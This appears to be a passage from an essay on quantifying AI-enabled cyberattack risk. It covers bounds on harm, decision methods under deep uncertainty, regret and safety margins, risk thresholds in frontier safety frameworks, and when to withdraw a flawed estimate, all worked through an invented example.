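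The measure may also stop mostly the attackers who cause little harm. In the earlier version of the case, where skilled and unskilled attackers each make half the attempts, the skilled ones cause about 96% of the harm. A measure that stopped every unskilled attacker at the second step, and no skilled ones, would produce a high count of blocked intruders but prevent less than 4% of the harm.

None of these problems involves the size of the total, so a more accurate estimate of yearly damage wouldn't reveal them. An auditor checking a ranking should therefore spend time on the structure of the risk model and on tests of the safeguards.

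### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound on harm can justify action. Suppose investigators have documented $7 million a year in damage caused by AI, and a $3 million safeguard would have halved it. The safeguard would have saved $3.5 million a year on those cases alone, so the company can justify buying it without knowing how many attacks went unreported.

The argument also needs an upper bound on the cost of acting. If the safeguard locks out security teams who use the same AI system to find and repair flaws, it may cause more than $3 million of damage elsewhere. Restrictions on release are especially hard to justify this way because nobody has a complete list of the benefits a system would have brought.

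Halstead and Righetti use their estimate for computer worms cautiously, arguing that billions of dollars a year in possible damage is reason enough for AI companies to test for the dangerous capability and consider safeguards if it appears. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the damage would be tens of millions of dollars a year, which is probably far more than the tests cost. But the experts they surveyed disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most, so the estimate isn't enough to decide what a company should do after a positive test.

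The $7 million is a lower bound, so the company can't use it to show that harm is below a limit of, say, $20 million. To certify the system, the company would need a credible argument that everything it left out adds up to less than $13 million. That argument would need evidence that further attacks are rare or small, since finding more attacks would raise the lower bound without lowering the upper bound.

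### Choosing under deep uncertainty

When people can't agree on the risk model or on the probabilities in it, decision researchers call this deep uncertainty. There are several methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, and they don't all lead to the same decision.

Value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Evidence is worth buying only if it could change the decision and costs no more than that gain. If the company treats the twelvefold range as a lognormal distribution, average harm is $22 million, so the $3 million safeguard is a good purchase on average. There is still about a one-in-three chance that harm is below $6 million and the money is wasted. Learning the exact harm first would be worth only about $0.5 million a year, because the most the company can waste is $3 million.

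Now suppose the only safeguard available is a stricter one that costs $20 million a year and prevents 90% of the harm. It pays for itself if the harm exceeds about $22 million a year, which is almost exactly the average. The same information would be worth about $9.5 million a year. A study is most valuable when the options look nearly equal and a mistake would be expensive, so a large uncertainty doesn't by itself justify a large study.

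But the calculation relies on the probabilities that are in doubt. An overconfident analyst who puts harm between $8 million and $12 million will conclude that further evidence about the $3 million safeguard is worth nothing, because no value in that range would change the decision.

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, compares the options across many possible futures and looks for one that does acceptably well in most of them. Analysts then search for the conditions in which it would fail. One common measure is regret, the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same future. Here are the yearly totals for harm and safeguards together, in millions of dollars:

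| Option | If harm without safeguards is 0.8 | If it is 10 | If it is 120 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.8 | 10 | 120 | 88 |
| $3 million, halves the harm | 3.4 | 8 | 63 | 31 |
| $20 million, prevents 90% | 20.1 | 21 | 32 | 19 |

A company that wants to minimize its largest regret buys the $20 million safeguard, while one that wants the lowest average cost buys the $3 million one. Both would reject doing nothing, a useful result given how little they know about the harm.

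Minimising regret gives great weight to the most extreme futures in the table. If the analyst had set the top of the range at $60 million instead of $120 million, the $3 million safeguard would have had the smallest maximum regret. The choice between the two safeguards changes at about $91 million, and nobody can estimate the top of such a range that precisely. A full analysis also takes more work, because it has to cover many more than three futures.

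With imprecise probabilities, the analyst uses a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. A cautious rule is to prefer one option to another only if its average result is better under every probability in the set. Suppose the experts can agree only that average harm is between $4 million and $40 million. The $3 million safeguard is worth its price under some of those averages but not all, so the rule doesn't settle whether to buy it. The rule does settle the choice between the two measures at the start of this section, because halving the second step's rate is better under every probability in the set.

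The method reflects how much is unknown, but it often leaves the decision open. Using the same set of probabilities, an insurer that wanted to be sure of not losing money on average would charge at least $40 million, while a client that wanted to be sure of not overpaying would offer at most $4 million. Someone then has to decide what to do when the rule gives no answer, and a company that carries on as before has chosen to accept the risk.

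A safety margin is the simplest of these methods. The company acts as if harm were several times the estimate. If the uncertainty is twelvefold, the estimate has to be below about $1.7 million before the company can claim that harm is below $20 million. If the errors in the inputs have a correlation of 0.2, the uncertainty is 27-fold and the estimate has to be below about $0.7 million. The invented estimate of $10 million is too high in either case.

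Engineers and inspectors can apply a margin without a simulation, but the company may pay for protection it doesn't need or delay a system that was safe. The margin has to match the likely error. In a template for safety frameworks that draws on the EU's Code of Practice, METR (2025) asks for "appropriate safety margins". Somebody still has to turn "appropriate" into a number, and a margin based on errors in the known inputs won't cover a scenario that the risk model leaves out.

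### Do numbers lend false precision?

One of the two main complaints from critics of quantified estimates is that people trust numbers too much. Touzet and colleagues favour quantifying AI risk but also warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that a more detailed risk model can make this worse when the data are poor, because it gives a false sense of accuracy.

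The other complaint is that a developer who wants to release a system can adjust the inputs until the estimated risk falls below the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists this incentive among the arguments against limits on estimated risk. In the invented case, lowering each of the five inputs by only 13% halves the estimate, and no single change would look suspicious.

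Defenders of quantified estimates reply that a company that releases a system accepts some chance of harm, whether or not anyone writes it down. Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, find the steps where AI adds most to the harm, state how uncertain an estimate is and check it against later evidence. They don't claim that numbers are more accurate than words. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

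The limits that companies and researchers have proposed for AI give each side some support. Most companies use capability thresholds, which describe what a system can do, usually in words rather than numbers. Jackson and colleagues quote several for cyberattacks in their white paper. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". A developer can reinterpret such words as easily as it can adjust a number, by deciding that the uplift it found was real but not meaningful, and an auditor would have no calculation to check. Google's threshold mentions "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a quantity, so anyone applying this threshold needs an estimate, even if they never write it down.

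Precise limits can be just as unhelpful when they apply to the wrong quantity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's conditions for releasing a system, which are that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and is dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Anyone can check these figures, but they don't limit harm. If users send a million restricted queries a year, a system just inside the first limit answers nearly 50,000 of them. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of working, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting an answer. The developer also says the benefits of release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, so a system that fails the test might still be released.

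A limit on risk itself would avoid that mistake. Koessler and colleagues suggest the form that a system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. For the invented case, a regulator might allow an increase of 10 points in the chance of at least two successful attacks in a year. Without AI, that chance is 9%. The three experts who estimated the third step's success rate with AI would reach these results:

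| Expert's estimate for the third step | Chance of two or more successes | Increase | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12% | 3 points | Yes |
| 0.05 | 26% | 17 points | No |
| 0.10 | 59% | 50 points | No |

The limit is clear, but a developer could meet it by choosing which expert to use. The critics are right that such an estimate can't certify the system. But unlike a verdict of "no meaningful uplift", the table shows which input the developer would have to defend.

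Older industries also have to compare uncertain estimates with limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The limits are a hundredfold apart, which leaves some room for error, but not enough for a mid-range estimate as uncertain as the invented one. If a reactor's estimated risk were one in 100,000, a twelvefold uncertainty in either direction would extend past both limits, so the estimate couldn't show which of the three zones the reactor was in.

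AI developers can also pass a risk limit through their choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many developers judge marginal risk, another name for uplift, against different baselines. In the invented case, the uplift is $5 million a year compared with a world without AI. If a rival's system already lets attackers succeed at the third step 4.5% of the time, the uplift compared with that rival is only $1 million. Repeated comparisons can also hide a growing total. Five successive releases that each add $4 million in yearly harm would all pass a limit of $5 million per release, but together they would add $20 million.

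Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding on a release. Estimates should "inform" decisions but not determine them. Although any error in the risk model carries over into the thresholds, a company that publishes a threshold before knowing how its next system will score can't easily tune the estimate to let that system through. But a company that only has to let estimates "inform" its decision can still say that other considerations mattered more. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set limits on risk.

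Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. A fixed requirement for AI might be that every request must pass through a filter before reaching the system. This would still make sense even if the risk estimate were ten times too low, and an auditor could check it from logs. Stronger guarantees about an AI system's own behaviour are harder to get, because nobody can yet derive that behaviour from its design.

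The critics are therefore right that a flawed estimate can't support certification. Their case is weaker for ranking safeguards and choosing what to measure, because the errors they cite often cancel out or have little effect on those decisions. They also object that estimates can be tuned to give a preferred result, but so can verbal ratings, and others can at least redo the calculation behind a number.

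### When to withdraw an estimate

When an input proves wrong, the people using the estimate need a rule for the decisions they based on it. A workable rule is to recalculate the range, suspend every decision the corrected range no longer supports, keep the rest, and publish what evidence would restore the estimate.

Take the faulty benchmark that affected the second and third steps of the invented case. After the correction, expected harm was between $10 million and $40 million a year and the uplift between $5 million and $35 million. The company had made four decisions:

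| Decision | What it depends on | After the correction | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without identity checks | Uplift below $10 million | $5 million to $35 million | Suspend |
| Buy the $3 million safeguard | Average harm above $6 million | Average harm can only be higher than before | Keep |
| Halve the second step's rate before cutting the third's by a fifth | The first prevents more harm | 50% against 20%, as before | Keep |
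| Hold $30 million for next year's losses | Rarely more than three successes a year | One to four successes expected | Suspend, and hold more meanwhile |

The corrected ranges account only for the benchmark fault, not for the other uncertainties. The company should apply the same decision rule to them as before. If it bought the safeguard because average harm exceeded $6 million, a correction that can only raise the average is no reason to cancel. The ranking of the two measures holds only if nobody used the faulty benchmark to estimate how well they work. If somebody did, the company should also suspend the decision based on that ranking.

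Suspending the release decision would mean switching on identity checks until the company had settled the question. Similarly, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, requires a developer that has signed it to add safeguards and assess a risk again from the beginning if it can't determine that the risk is acceptable. The chapter also recognises a role for the precautionary principle when scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment. Under that approach, a developer can't carry on just because it has lost its estimate.

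The rule should work in the other direction too. If a correction lowered the estimate of average harm to $2 million a year, the $3 million safeguard would no longer be worth its cost. It would still be sensible to check the correction before switching the safeguard off, since the correction may also contain an error and a few months' delay costs less than $1 million.

A flawed estimate can be withdrawn in part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the overall risk figure in its Reactor Safety Study but not the method. Anthropic's inactive filters directly undermined only decisions about the contractor traffic, though decisions that relied on the same staff checks also needed to be reviewed again.

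A verbal rating such as "very low" is much harder to reassess when an input proves unreliable, because it has no range to recalculate. A company can still record which facts each rating depends on. METR found Anthropic's February argument about automated research inadequate but accepted the rating because of later evidence. The rating therefore needed a new justification and date, even though its wording could stay the same.

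The evidence needed to restore an estimate should be specific enough that people can tell when they have it. In the invented case, the uplift is below $10 million if fewer than 7.5 in every 1,000 attackers who break in go on to copy and lock the data. If the true figure is 5 in 1,000, the company would need roughly 3,400 realistic trials to show with 95% confidence that it is below 7.5, and more if the rate observed in the trials is higher than the true one. The company may decide that permanent identity checks are cheaper. If it runs the trials, it should set a deadline for the results. Otherwise a suspended estimate could stay on file for years, and someone who didn't know about the fault might start using it again.
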